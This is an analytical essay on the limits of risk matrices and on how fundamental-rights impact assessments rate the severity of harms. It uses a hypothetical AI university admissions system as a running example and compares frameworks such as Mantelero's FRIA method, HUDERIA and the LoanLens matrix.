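Multiplying bin numbers differs from multiplying a probability by a loss because the numbers are of a different kind. On an ordinal scale, such as the finishing places in a race, numbers give only the order. The runner in second place may be a second or an hour behind the winner. On a cardinal scale, the distances between numbers also have a meaning. Weight is cardinal, and because zero means no weight, it also makes sense to say that one parcel is twice as heavy as another. Krisper, following the psychologist S. S. Stevens, points out that multiplication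 requires a scale like weight. The pump company's severity levels, from negligible to fatal, are only ordinal.

With a true unit, the choice of unit makes no difference to the ranking. If one risk has twice the expected loss of another in pounds, it also has twice the expected loss in pence. Ordinal levels have no unit, so any numbers in the right order will do, and a different choice can reverse the ranking. Compare an improbable death with a remote chance of an injury that needs treatment, using the five levels of the pump's matrix:

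| Numbers for the five levels, mildest or rarest first | Improbable death | Remote major injury | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Injury |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1 × 16 = 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Death |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 (a low score is worse) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 3 = 12 | Death |

Krisper lists all three numberings as options, and five of the 30 oil-industry papers used descending scores.

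Hospitals sometimes rate a failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection on ordinal scales from 1 to 10, then multiply the three scores. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, give an example of two failures that both score 192, one as 3 × 8 × 8 and the other as 8 × 3 × 8. One more point of severity adds 64 to the first score but only 24 to the second, because of the multiplication rather than any decision that extra severity should matter more in the first case.

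The pump company avoids this error by deciding separately what to put in each cell instead of multiplying levels. This requires a judgement about how much each outcome matters. Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that any risk assessment needs such a judgement, even one with excellent data. In Wall's example, a simulation predicts the cost of earthquakes over 20 years. A decision-maker who regards costs above 20 units as a loss finds a significant risk, while another who sets the threshold above 28 finds none in the same simulation.

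### Different people, different cells

A matrix can also fail because people disagree about where a risk belongs. In *Are We Objective?* (2019), University of Melbourne researchers gave seven fictional projects to 77 professionals from four local water authorities, all of whom made decisions about water projects and had assessed risks before. The participants used their own employer's procedure to score each project's likelihood and consequence, then multiplied the two scores, for a maximum of 25.

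For one routine project, about 95% of assessors would be expected to give scores between roughly 1 and 15, from the bottom of "low" to almost the top of "high". For other projects, the range extended to "extreme". Comparing only people from the same authority made little difference. A team at work might agree more closely, since these participants assessed whole projects rather than particular hazards, and two of them may have had different mishaps in mind.

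The problem remains when the cases are more specific. Karanikas and Kaspers (2016), in *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, asked ten accident investigators at a large European airline to assess 12 real events. Their agreement on the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk was low to moderate.

People can disagree about how severe an incident is. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses*, 110 nurses rated a mislabelled specimen as moderate harm, while 103 rated it as a "sentinel event", a category for the gravest incidents. They agreed much more about surgery on the wrong part of the body, which 271 considered permanent harm. Wrong-site surgery has already injured someone, whereas a mislabelled specimen might lead to a repeated blood test or to the wrong treatment. Cox points out that nobody can classify severity objectively when the consequences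 are uncertain.

Shebl and colleagues compared the judgements of two hospital teams with three years of incident reports about the same two antibiotics. The teams expected most failures to recur at least once a month, while staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The comparison covers only 13 incidents, and staff may not report every error, so the teams were not necessarily wrong about frequency. But they overlooked missed doses, the most common problem in the reports.

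### What the matrix is good for

Filling in a matrix gets people with different knowledge to discuss the same hazard. Shebl and colleagues criticised their method but found that it helped staff from several professions map and understand how a hospital gives a drug. The finished matrix also records the team's estimates, so its members can correct any that prove wrong. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep the matrix for similar reasons, provided that it informs decisions without determining them.

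The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends a more ambitious use, which is screening issues to help staff decide which to treat first and which to set aside for now. Ranking errors matter more in screening than in discussion, because a matrix that ranks a smaller risk above a larger one may leave the larger one among those that nobody examines further. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for published studies showing that matrices improve risk management decisions and found none.

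Better design reduces some of the errors. The Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?* describes a matrix whose cells grow larger as the risk increases and whose scales show how steeply the risk rises. People using this version answered 11 of 18 comparison questions correctly. The British government adopted its shape for the 2020 National Risk Register.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the grid but does not multiply severity by probability. Forecasters compare the probability of each severity level with thresholds, and their judgements are then scored against what happened, with a missed event penalised more on average than a false alarm. This works for a warning service because forecasters soon learn whether the hazard occurred.

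### Faults that come from the grid

*Transitioning Workplace Risk Assessments From Qualitative to Quantitative* describes a chart that replaces the matrix's cells with curves of equal risk. Both axes run from 0 to 100, and risk is likelihood times severity, divided by 100. Risk A scores 16.8 and risk B scores 23.0, which is the right order. The chart also removes the sudden jumps at cell boundaries and the large differences within a cell, so those faults come from the grid. Assessors can still disagree, because someone has to decide that B's severity is 59 rather than 41.

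The cells also make it impossible to add risks up. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an ISO standard which states that no particular number of low risks is equivalent to a medium one. The pump company had this problem with 12 potential causes of patient death, which each carried a tolerable risk but together carried an intolerable one.

None of these faults depends on the kind of harm, so a matrix would have them too if the company that sells the admissions system adopted one. Suppose the company used the pump's probability bands for the 4,000 people who apply from group B each year. The top band starts at 1 in 1,000. A system whose bias denied 4 of these applicants a place would fall in the same cell as one whose bias denied 400 a place, and reducing the number from 400 to 40 would not change the rating.

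Adding rows at the top of the matrix would solve that problem. It is harder to check whether the matrix correctly ranks a biased admission decision against a manipulative course recommendation. Without an agreed number for the severity of each harm, the company could not draw the curves that would show whether the matrix had ranked them in the wrong order.

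## What is the harm when a right is violated and nobody is injured?

The admissions company has to write down what a harm is before it can rate its severity. The pump's engineers could write "death" or "emergency treatment". Many rights violations cause no such injury, and legal philosophers disagree about whether to call them harms.

### A nap in a stranger's bed

A stranger enters your home without permission while you are out, naps in your bed and leaves. You never find out, and the visit has no further effects. Most people would still say that the stranger wronged you. Edwards discusses this case in *Harm Principles*. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein used it against the "harm principle", the idea that the state may make conduct a crime only to prevent harm. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues that liberals should give up the principle and start instead from each person's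 sovereignty over a sphere of their own.

Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, examines a later version of the idea, in which your rights over your body and property are a form of authority over other people. Whether anyone may sleep in your bed depends on your say-so. You might have agreed if the stranger had asked, but the decision was yours, whether or not the stranger damaged anything. Gardner thinks this authority still needs a justification, and suggests it may be justified because people treat things less wastefully and less cruelly overall when owners have wide control over them. If so, the rule against entering rests on its consequences, even though this nap had none.

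Whether the nap harmed you depends on the baseline, and Edwards describes three. You are no worse off than you were just before the stranger came in, and no worse off than if the stranger had stayed away. But you are worse off than you were entitled to be, because you were entitled to a home that nobody enters without permission. Under this third baseline, any violation of a right can count as a harm. The draft European standard counts even lawful interferences with rights as harms.

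Edwards reports an objection from the philosopher Antony Duff that the harm principle becomes vacuous if people widen "harm" to cover any wrong they want to prohibit. A risk assessor would have a similar problem if "harm" meant only that someone violated a right, because the entry in the harm column would repeat the legal verdict without adding anything about what happened to the person.

Edwards would keep the narrower meaning and still allow bans on harmless acts, because banning a whole type of act can prevent the harm that some instances cause. Novice drivers who think they are experts will ignore a ban on dangerous driving, but some of them will obey a speed limit, so the limit has to apply to everyone, including real experts on empty roads. The admissions company could ban covert profiling for the same reason, since some engineers who are sure their profiling is harmless will be wrong.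 The rule is sensible, but this argument bases it on what might happen to other applicants rather than on what the company did to the one it profiled.

### Three applicants with nothing to show

The university's system could wrong applicants in several ways without costing anyone a place.

Suppose the system takes five points off the score of anyone who has volunteered for a certain community association, because past admissions staff undervalued that work. Nearly all the volunteers are from group B. The deduction biases the ranking, but it changes no admission decisions this year. Of the 300 applicants who lose points, 60 still get in, and the other 240 would have been rejected anyway.

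Or suppose the application website infers from an applicant's typing and late-night visits that they probably have depression. The company stores the guess for a year and then deletes it, and nobody ever looks at it. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) counts it as a privacy violation to infer more than people openly disclose. It also warns that others can act on an inference even when it is false, though in this case nobody does.

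Finally, a rejected applicant has no way to contest the decision. The application was weak, and a proper review would have confirmed the rejection.

### Respected or violated

*Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes an approach that treats a right as either respected or violated, with nothing in between. It discusses the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who see fundamental rights as moral boundaries that protect human dignity. On their view, crossing a boundary without justification is a serious wrong, whatever the consequences. The paper also cites the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt, who points out that the EU's Court of Justice does not require proof of harm to find that a right has been violated.

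Courts have long treated unauthorised entry onto land as a wrong even when it causes no damage. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms* reprints part of an American judgment from 1835, *Dougherty v. Stepp*. A man had walked onto someone else's unfenced land with a surveyor and measured part of it, claiming it as his own. He marked no trees and cut no bushes, and the trial judge told the jury that this was not a trespass. The appeal court disagreed, holding that every unauthorised entry is a trespass.

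If rights are boundaries, the company violated the applicant's privacy by creating the secret profile, because it had no right to guess at the applicant's mental health. Deleting the guess does not undo the violation. On the same view, if applicants have a right to contest decisions, the university violates the rights of all 15,000 people it rejects, including those with weak applications.

If violations don't differ in severity, a severity scale has only one level and a risk matrix has only one column, which gives the company much less help in deciding what to fix first. Yeung and Bygrave accept that reading five years of someone's diaries is worse than reading one letter, but they deny that such differences allow anyone to rank violations neatly from trivial to serious.

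EU law nevertheless tells organisations to assess how likely and how severe the risks to rights are. Yeung and Bygrave reconcile the two by separating clear violations from borderline cases. A company must not go ahead with a clear violation. In a borderline case, where nobody yet knows whether a court would find a violation, the greater the risk, the stronger the safeguards it needs. Malgieri and Santos read this as treating risk as uncertainty about what the law forbids. They object that an assessor has little basis for judging the risk except how closely a case resembles a clear violation, and that people may disagree about which violations are clear.

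A violation is also harder to identify in university admissions than when someone sleeps in your bed without permission. The bed is yours, so you decide who sleeps in it. Applicants have no such authority over the university's places, and most will be rejected. Their right is to have the university decide in a certain way, so nobody can tell whether the university has violated it until someone defines which ways of deciding are wrongful.

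### Counting only the damage

An assessor could instead ignore boundaries and record only the damage that people suffer, an approach that an engineer who has worked on infusion pumps would know how to apply. Malgieri and Santos see advantages in this. Assessors can take a list of recognised types of damage from statutes and court cases, set a minimum level below which a loss is only a nuisance, and estimate how likely each loss is.

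*What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) explains that a breach of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The claimant must have suffered actual damage. But the Court of Justice has interpreted "damage" generously. According to Malgieri and Santos, it has rejected any minimum level of seriousness and held that even the fear that someone will misuse one's data can qualify.

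Measuring harm by damage gives some odd results in the university example. The secret profile causes no damage as long as the applicant doesn't know about it, but it may cause damage if the applicant finds out and becomes afraid. The company could therefore reduce the measured harm by hiding its profiling better.

Suppose 15,000 applicants cannot contest a public institution's decisions about them, and a proper review would have admitted 30 of them. The decisions damage only those 30. They have more to complain about than the other 14,970, and an account on which everyone's right is equally violated misses this difference. But the other 14,970 also asked the institution to justify a decision about their lives, or could have asked, and would have received no justification.

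Someone who counts only damage still has a good reason to object to the biased ranking, because it could cause damage later. If a nurse types the wrong dose and corrects it in time, the pump's engineers record no injury, but they still treat the error as a warning. Similarly, nobody lost a place this year because of the five-point deduction, but some volunteers will probably be close to the cut-off next year, so the company should remove the deduction now.

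The reply works less well for the profile. A thief could have stolen the guess while it was on the company's server, but once the company has deleted it, the reply shows at most that something bad could have happened. The applicant then has a complaint only if exposing people to a risk is itself a wrong.

Counting damage also favours harms that are easy to measure. Malgieri and Santos argue that people can measure damage effectively only in economics and medicine. An assessor who relies on those two fields will tend to dismiss a violation that costs no money and makes nobody ill.

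### Grading the interference

Malgieri and Santos propose a middle position. A right is either violated or not, but interference with it comes in degrees, which an assessor can grade even when no damage follows. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is worse, filming them through their living-room window is worse still, and filming them in the toilet is among the worst interferences. This order doesn't depend on whether the person finds out or whether anyone watches the film.

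The EU's Court of Justice already reasons this way when it applies the proportionality test. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 case about governments' access to communications data, it held that judging whether a limit on rights is justified requires "measuring the seriousness of the interference" and checking that the public interest at stake is important enough. The court in *Dougherty v. Stepp* also combined a yes-or-no question with a question of degree. Any unauthorised entry was a trespass, but the damages could depend on what the intruder did on the land.

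This lets the admissions company record how serious an interference is. Guessing that an applicant has depression is a more serious interference than guessing that the applicant likes football, even if nobody reads either guess. Taking fifty points off the volunteers' scores is worse than taking off five, and giving no reasons is worse than giving them late. Each of these comparisons involves a single right. Comparing across rights, such as ranking a secret profile against a biased score, is much harder.

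The middle position may count too much as interference. If staring counts, so does almost all social contact, and an assessor could list pages of interferences that nobody minds. A low grade can also mislead. The nap was a mild interference compared with a burglary, but a company that sent its staff to sleep in customers' beds could not defend itself by saying the interference was mild. A company can use grades to decide what to fix first, but they don't show whether an interference was justified.

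### What makes discrimination wrong?

An assessor can't grade the interference in the case of the 300 volunteers without some idea of what was wrong with it. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) gives the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson's definition of discrimination as treating people differently because of a perceived difference between them. Refusing a driving licence to someone who cannot see well enough to drive is discrimination in this sense, but it isn't wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes other cases wrong, and assessors who followed different philosophers would record different facts.

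One answer is that victims lose opportunities. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) cites the legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan, who counts an adequate range of valuable opportunities among the basic goods of a good life. An assessor who cared only about opportunities would count the places that applicants lost to bias. The five-point deduction would score zero because no applicant lost a place to it. This count is easy to check, but it would be the same if applicants had lost those places because a clerk accidentally deleted their applications, and most people think discrimination is worse than a clerical error.

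The philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as mattering less than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on what it means in a particular society, so it need not involve malice or cause a loss. A system that took five points off everyone whose surname began with M would be unfair and foolish, but it would not demean them, because no society has treated people with such names as inferior. An assessor following Hellman would have to record the history of group B and what the deduction implies about the group's standing. It is less clear that a number inside a model can demean anyone if nobody ever sees it.

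Eidelson's account handles the buried number better. On this account, discrimination is wrong when it fails to respect someone's standing as a person, for example by relying on a wrongful generalisation. An assessor applying it would look at how the system reached its scores and find that it had marked 300 people down because of whom they volunteered with, not the work they did.

The philosopher Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can deny people, among other things, the freedom to decide how to live without having to treat traits such as their ethnic origin as a disadvantage. Suppose students hear that volunteering for the association loses applicants points. Some leave it off their applications and others quit. An assessor following Moreau would try to count the people who had changed their plans in this way. That number could grow for years even if nobody lost a place.

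| What makes discrimination wrong | What the assessor records | Entry for the five-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Lost opportunity | Places lost because of bias | None this year |
| Demeaning treatment (Hellman) | What the treatment implies about the group's worth | Serious if it implies that group B's work is worth less |
| Disrespect for persons (Eidelson) | How the system judged each applicant | 300 people misjudged |
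| Denied freedom (Moreau) | Plans that people change to avoid the penalty | Few at first, more as word spreads |

The choice also affects what would count as a remedy. If a harsher deduction cost group B 100 places, the university could give the group 100 extra places and keep the system as it was. The net count of lost opportunities would fall to zero, although the extra places might go to different people. But the system would still mark down the volunteers, and students would still have a reason to hide what they had done.

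These theories mostly grew out of cases in which people discriminated. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) raises the possibility that algorithmic discrimination differs in important ways from the classical kind and needs different counter-measures. The system has no contempt for group B, and whether that makes its deduction less wrong depends on which theory is right. The lack of contempt doesn't change the number of lost places, but it matters a great deal if the wrong lies in a prejudiced attitude.

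### Harms that no individual bears

Some harms are hard to find by looking at one person at a time. Suppose a popular chatbot describes one party's policies slightly more warmly than another's, and 1 voter in 200 changes sides as a result. These voters freely chose a party they had come to prefer, and none lost money, health or the right to vote. In a close election, the chatbot has still changed who governs. Kloza and colleagues list damage to elections, law and justice, and public debate among the consequences for society.

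An institution can be harmed in a similar way. Appeals help a university discover faults in its admissions process. If nobody can contest a decision, the university loses that information, and even successful applicants have less reason to trust that they earned their places. Malgieri and Santos quote a former joint advisory body of Europe's data protection authorities, which gave loss of social trust as an example of an effect that risk assessments should include.

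*The Theory of Artificial Immutability* summarises the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon's view that discrimination is wrong when it subordinates social groups. If the deduction lasts for twenty years, the association may struggle to find volunteers and other universities may adopt the same low opinion of its work. No single applicant's file would show this. A system can also create new groups, such as applicants who use an old phone and type slowly. These applicants don't know that they have anything in common, so they are unlikely to complain together.

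An assessor would do better to record a distorted election in a separate entry, as harm to the election itself. Dividing the harm among millions of voters gives each of them a share too small to record. Groups and institutions consist of people, so any harm to them may ultimately show up in someone's life, but that doesn't help the assessor find it.

The law only partly covers such entries. Kloza and colleagues note that data protection law protects identifiable people, not societal groups. The AI Act's test for whether a system is high-risk refers to the rights of "natural persons" (individual human beings). But the legal scholar Marion Ho-Dac, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026), argues that the Act may extend the protection of public interests by restating them as fundamental rights. This is easiest when an individual holds the right, as with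 the right to vote. It is less obvious who holds a right to an election whose outcome was not decided by a chatbot.

### Lists of consequences

An assessor is likely to start with a list of harms. Data protection lawyers have written many, and Kloza and colleagues review them. The fullest they found, by Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, includes physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Ryan Calo separates objective harms, such as identity theft, from subjective ones, such as fear. Ignacio Cofone adds harms to democracy, and Britain's data protection regulator adds harms to society, including the environmental cost of storing data.

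Kloza and colleagues combine these lists into one. They separate consequences for individuals, for society and for the organisations that handle the data (fines, for example). For individuals, they distinguish "substantive" consequences, such as financial loss or discrimination, from "formal" ones, which are breaches of the law that may not damage anyone. The formal category lets the assessor record the secret profile, which a list of damages would leave out.

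The "formal" category does not fit a covert guess about someone's depression very well. It groups the guess with a breach of the rules on sending data abroad, which might be only a missing document. The label suggests a problem with the company's paperwork, but by making the guess the company has wronged a person.

The categories also overlap. If the profile leaked, the applicant might suffer distress, embarrassment and discrimination by an employer. An assessor who listed each of these in a separate row and added up the rows could count the same loss more than once. The GDPR's own list of risks is even less orderly. Malgieri and Santos complain that it mixes losses, violations of rights and activities that are merely sensitive, such as handling health data.

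Kloza and colleagues recognise that broad categories can lead assessors to overlook harms that don't come easily to mind. They also find that assessors sometimes call something a risk when it is certain to happen, such as the lack of any way to contest the university's decisions. They propose adding a searchable database of specific consequences. Their sample entry comes from a court case about a public register of company owners, in which a businessman feared that criminals would kidnap him and his family while they were in Africa. The entry could help an assessor because few people would think of kidnapping when designing a company register.

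Such a database would draw on court cases, news reports and organisations' own records, which mainly contain harms that somebody noticed. To widen the range, Kloza and colleagues would add dystopian fiction, including *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. But even with a complete list, the admissions company would have to decide whether to enter 300 under "discrimination", for the volunteers whose work the system undervalued, or zero, because none of them lost a place.

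## Can interferences with rights be ranked by severity?

After the admissions company decides which harms to list, it has to rate the severity of each. The pump's engineers could borrow a scale that ran from discomfort to death, but there are several scales for rights. These scales often use the same words for different things, and the way they combine ratings can reverse the result.

### How grave, how many and how hard to undo

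Most of these scales draw on the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the United Nations endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, as Malgieri and Santos quote them, a company should judge the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the impact is, and scope is how many people suffer it. Irremediable character is the extent to which those people cannot be returned to a position at least as good as the one they had before.

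Suppose the admissions website makes its secret guess about depression for all 20,000 applicants. The guess rates high on scale because it concerns a sensitive matter, and high on scope because it covers every applicant. The company can delete the guess, but if an admissions officer has read it, nobody can make the officer forget. The five-point deduction affects only 300 people, and the company can undo it completely by rescoring the applications before the university sends out its decisions. Once term has started, the deduction is much harder to put right.

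The UN human rights office's guide to the principles adds that any one of the three features is enough to make an impact severe. A factory fire that kills one worker is severe even though its scope is one person. The American military's accident table works the same way, since any one of the outcomes listed for a category puts an accident in it.

Under the principles, companies use severity to decide which impacts to deal with first, and the commentary treats severity as relative to a company's other impacts. A company's most severe impact may therefore be minor, or its least severe one terrible. The ranking can help a company decide where to begin but not whether to go ahead, which is the decision an engineer needs an acceptability criterion to make.

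In November 2024 the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA uses the three UN features, calling the last one reversibility, and adds probability, which brings it close to the engineers' definition of risk.

In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) criticises the scale in an earlier (2021) proposal for HUDERIA, as well as models from Canada and the Netherlands. The Canadian government's questionnaire adds up points for the answers and converts the total into one of four levels. This can go wrong because points for a threat to someone's liberty go into the same sum as points for an algorithm that is hard to explain, and a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another.

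### Things an assessor can check

Malgieri and Santos object that "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude" are only synonyms for severity, so defining severity in those terms does not help an assessor judge it. They propose replacing these words with three groups of more specific questions, which the assessor answers with "low", "medium" or "high".

One group of factors concerns the law. Legislators and courts sometimes indicate which breaches they consider worse. For example, the European Court of Human Rights has called the right to life and the prohibition of torture the "most fundamental provisions" of the Convention. A breach also counts as more serious when one party owes the other a duty of care, as an employer, a hospital or a university does. The assessor then looks at how long the breach lasts, how often it recurs, how widely it extends, whether it is reversible and how many separate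 rules it violates.

Another group concerns how the breach is perceived by society, by the groups most exposed to it, and by individuals. The last group covers effects on people's money, time, physical and mental health, and relationships, as well as lost opportunities such as a university place. It also covers how many people are affected and how reversible the effects are.

The company could fill in part of such a form for its two problems as follows.

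| Question | Secret guess about depression | Five-point deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Does a duty of care make it worse? | Yes, the applicants depend on the university | Yes, for the same reason |
| How long does it last? | One year, until deletion | As long as the model stays in use |
| How many people does it reach? | 20,000 | 300 |
| How do those people see it? | They don't know about it | They don't know about it |
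| What have they lost? | Nothing so far | Nothing so far |
| Can the company reverse it? | Yes, unless someone has read the guess | Yes, until the decisions go out |

The form records more than a count of damage, which would put both entries at zero. It also shows the company what to find out next, such as who has had access to the guesses.

Malgieri and Santos give no formula for turning the answers into a verdict. They want the assessor to look at the interference as a whole, because the factors affect one another. Some of the questions also overlap. Reversibility appears under both the law and real life, and so does the number of people, although the first count covers everyone the breach involves and the second only those who suffer for it. (The UN's "scope" is closest to what Malgieri and Santos call "scale", a trap for anyone comparing the two.)

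Counting broken rules is also problematic, because one act can break several rules that exist for the same reason. In Malgieri and Santos's example, a company that fails to tell people they can withdraw their consent breaks at least four such provisions of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a claimant can't collect compensation several times for one act just because it broke several provisions.

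The method works best where a specific law already protects the right, because the assessor starts by looking for a broken rule. Data protection and employment discrimination have detailed rules. The website that steers a hesitant applicant from medicine to food science is harder to assess because the assessor must first establish which rule, if any, it breaks. Malgieri and Santos accept that the link between a fundamental right and ordinary legislation is not always clear.

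Malgieri and Santos also leave intention out of severity, and think it should affect the fine instead. Yeung and Bygrave would count a deliberate violation as worse than an accidental one. An engineer would agree with Malgieri and Santos, because a burn is just as severe whether or not the designer was careless. This is less clear for discrimination, where part of the wrong may lie in contempt for a group.

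### Four levels for each right

Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, has developed a method that is simpler to apply. It is meant for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to carry out before they use a high-risk system. The European Commission is preparing its own FRIA questionnaire and asked for comments on it in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

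The assessor takes one right at a time and makes four ratings, each of which is low, medium, high or very high:

- Probability is how likely the harm is.
- Exposure is how many people it could reach.
- Gravity is how serious the harm would be for them.
- Effort is how hard it would be to overcome the harm and reverse its effects.

One table combines probability and exposure into likelihood, a second combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on the right concerned. The lowest level of effort covers harms such as irritation and time spent correcting a record, while the highest covers lasting harm that people may never overcome.

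*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the method for scientists applying for EU research funding. The Commission's research directorate published this note in May 2026, with a legal notice that it is not official EU guidance. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the note rates each right separately on the four-level scale, without numeric scores or averaging across rights.

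Mantelero rates the impact on each right separately because a low impact on one right cannot offset a high impact on another. If the admissions system has a very high impact on non-discrimination and a low impact on freedom of expression, the average might be "medium", but being able to speak freely does not compensate applicants for discrimination.

Separate ratings also correct a problem that Mantelero found in data protection assessments. Organisations are supposed to consider all rights in these assessments, but in practice they pay limited attention to rights other than data protection and justify their decisions in data protection terms. An assessor might then conclude that the admissions company stores its scores securely and deletes them on time, without ever asking whether the scores are fair.

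The Catalan data protection authority has turned the method into free software. The user describes the system, selects the rights it could affect, makes the four ratings for each right and enters the planned safeguards, and the tool then recalculates the residual risk (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). A working group led by Mantelero released the underlying model in January 2025. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page Catalan form that combines this assessment with the data protection impact assessment, contains the same sequence of tables.

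The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. Two organisations that enter the same four ratings will get the same result, but they may choose different ratings for the same harm. The admissions company still has to decide whether a secret guess about someone's depression is a "medium" or a "high" harm, and a definition based on moderate or serious prejudice to a right leaves most of that decision to the company. Malgieri and Santos's complaint about synonyms also applies to Mantelero's method. They note that it breaks gravity down into intensity, consequences and duration, but that these elements need further work before an assessor can use them.

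If the assessor rates exposure as a share of the people concerned, the rating depends on who those people are. The 300 volunteers are 1.5% of all applicants, equal in number to 7.5% of the applicants in group B, and nearly everyone who has worked for the community association, so the rating could be low or very high.

Rating one right at a time can also hide how harms accumulate. Malgieri and Santos take an example from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, in which a digital product has three separate impacts, each affecting 5 people out of 100. Each impact looks small when rated alone, but if the same five people suffer all three, and all of them are women who defend human rights, someone may be persecuting them. An assessor would notice this only by comparing who is affected in each of the three ratings.

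### How a 10 becomes a 6

A competing method does use numbers. Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, present a framework called FRIAct, written by staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo together with legal scholars. They try it out on an AI system called LoanLens. Their matrix for the period before the system goes into use includes these rows:

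| Right | Intensity | Effort of remediation | Severity | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Freedom to conduct a business | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 6% |
| Family and professional life | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5% |
| Liberty and security | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4% |

Severity is the average of intensity and effort, so dignity gets (10 + 2) ÷ 2 = 6. Impact is severity multiplied by likelihood. The percentage is a share of the maximum impact score, not the chance that anything will happen. If each scale runs up to 10, that maximum is 100, and 6% means 6 points out of 100.

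A second matrix covers the period after the system goes into use and adds a rating for robustness. For dignity, the average of a likelihood of 1 and a robustness of 2 is 1.5, which raises the impact to 9%. The same rule reproduces 17 of the 18 impact scores in the two matrices. The exception is family and professional life in the second matrix, where 5 × 1.5 should give 7.5% but the score is listed as 6.75%. This may be a copying error, since 6.75% is the correct score for the rights of the elderly, two rows above.

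Someone who sees only the severity score of 6 for dignity can't tell that the intensity was 10. An interference rated 6 for both intensity and effort to repair would get the same score. Because severity is the average of the two ratings, a one-point drop in repair effort cancels a one-point rise in intensity. Cosentini and colleagues would need a reason for weighting the two ratings equally rather than in some other proportion.

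The choice of rule can also change which interference ranks as worse. Suppose the admissions company scores its secret profile 10 for intensity and 2 for effort, because deleting it takes a few minutes. It scores a wrongful rejection 7 for intensity and 6 for effort.

| Way of combining the ratings | Secret profile | Wrongful rejection | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6 | 6.5 | Rejection |
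| Product | 20 | 42 | Rejection |
| Higher of the two | 10 | 7 | Profile |

The last rule is closest to the UN's approach, in which one bad feature is enough to make an interference severe. But unlike averaging, it ignores the difference between a grave interference that the company can repair and an equally grave one that it can't.

Averaging also lets a company lower its severity score by being optimistic about repair. With an intensity of 10, lowering the effort from 8 to 2 cuts the severity from 9 to 6. A company that wants a better score will find it easier to promise a quick correction than to deny that a decision was humiliating. That promise does little for applicants who never learn about the profile and so never ask for its deletion.

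The result for dignity is also odd because the matrix gives it the same score as the freedom to conduct a business. Lawyers generally regard human dignity as an absolute right, whereas the law allows many limits on that freedom. A company can reasonably estimate how likely it is to violate an absolute right, but it is not allowed to violate the right just because the score is low.

Cosentini and colleagues partly guard against these problems. They score each right separately instead of merging all the rights into one score. They average the risk levels of the answers in the questionnaire that accompanies the matrix, but certain high-risk answers act as "blockers" that can override the average. The matrix itself has no comparable rule, though an intensity of 10 could have served as a blocker.

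The number of people does not have a column in the LoanLens matrix at all. The other methods include it, though in different places:

| Method | What makes an interference severe | Where the number of people counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Gravity, number of people, irremediability | In severity | An order of priority |
| HUDERIA | The same three | In severity | A judgement that also considers probability |
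| Malgieri and Santos | Legal, perceived and practical factors | In severity, twice | Low, medium or high for each factor |
| Mantelero and the Catalan tool | Gravity and effort to reverse | In likelihood | Low to very high for each right |
| LoanLens matrix | Intensity and effort to reverse | No column | A percentage for each right |

Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact about the secret profile and still report different severities. An assessor following the UN would rate it as more severe because it covers 20,000 applicants, while one using the Catalan tool would raise the likelihood instead of the severity.

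### Money as the unit

Averaging intensity and effort is a problem because they have no common unit. Money could serve as one, and courts already assign sums of money to violations of rights.

In *Bindl v Commission* (January 2025), the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a German visitor to one of its websites. Bindl had registered for an event through a "Sign in with Facebook" link, which sent Bindl's IP address, a number that identifies a device on the internet, to Facebook's parent company in the United States. At the time, the EU did not recognise American data protection as adequate. Bindl had lost no money, but the court accepted that the transfer had left Bindl uncertain about what would happen to the data.

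If the admissions company used this figure for its secret profiles, 20,000 of them would be valued at €8 million. The company could then compare that amount with the cost of removing the software that makes the profiles, much as the pump company compared deaths with the price of barcode scanners. But if a death counts as €1 million, roughly the order of magnitude HSE used in 2001, 2,500 transferred IP addresses would be as bad as one death, which hardly anyone would accept.

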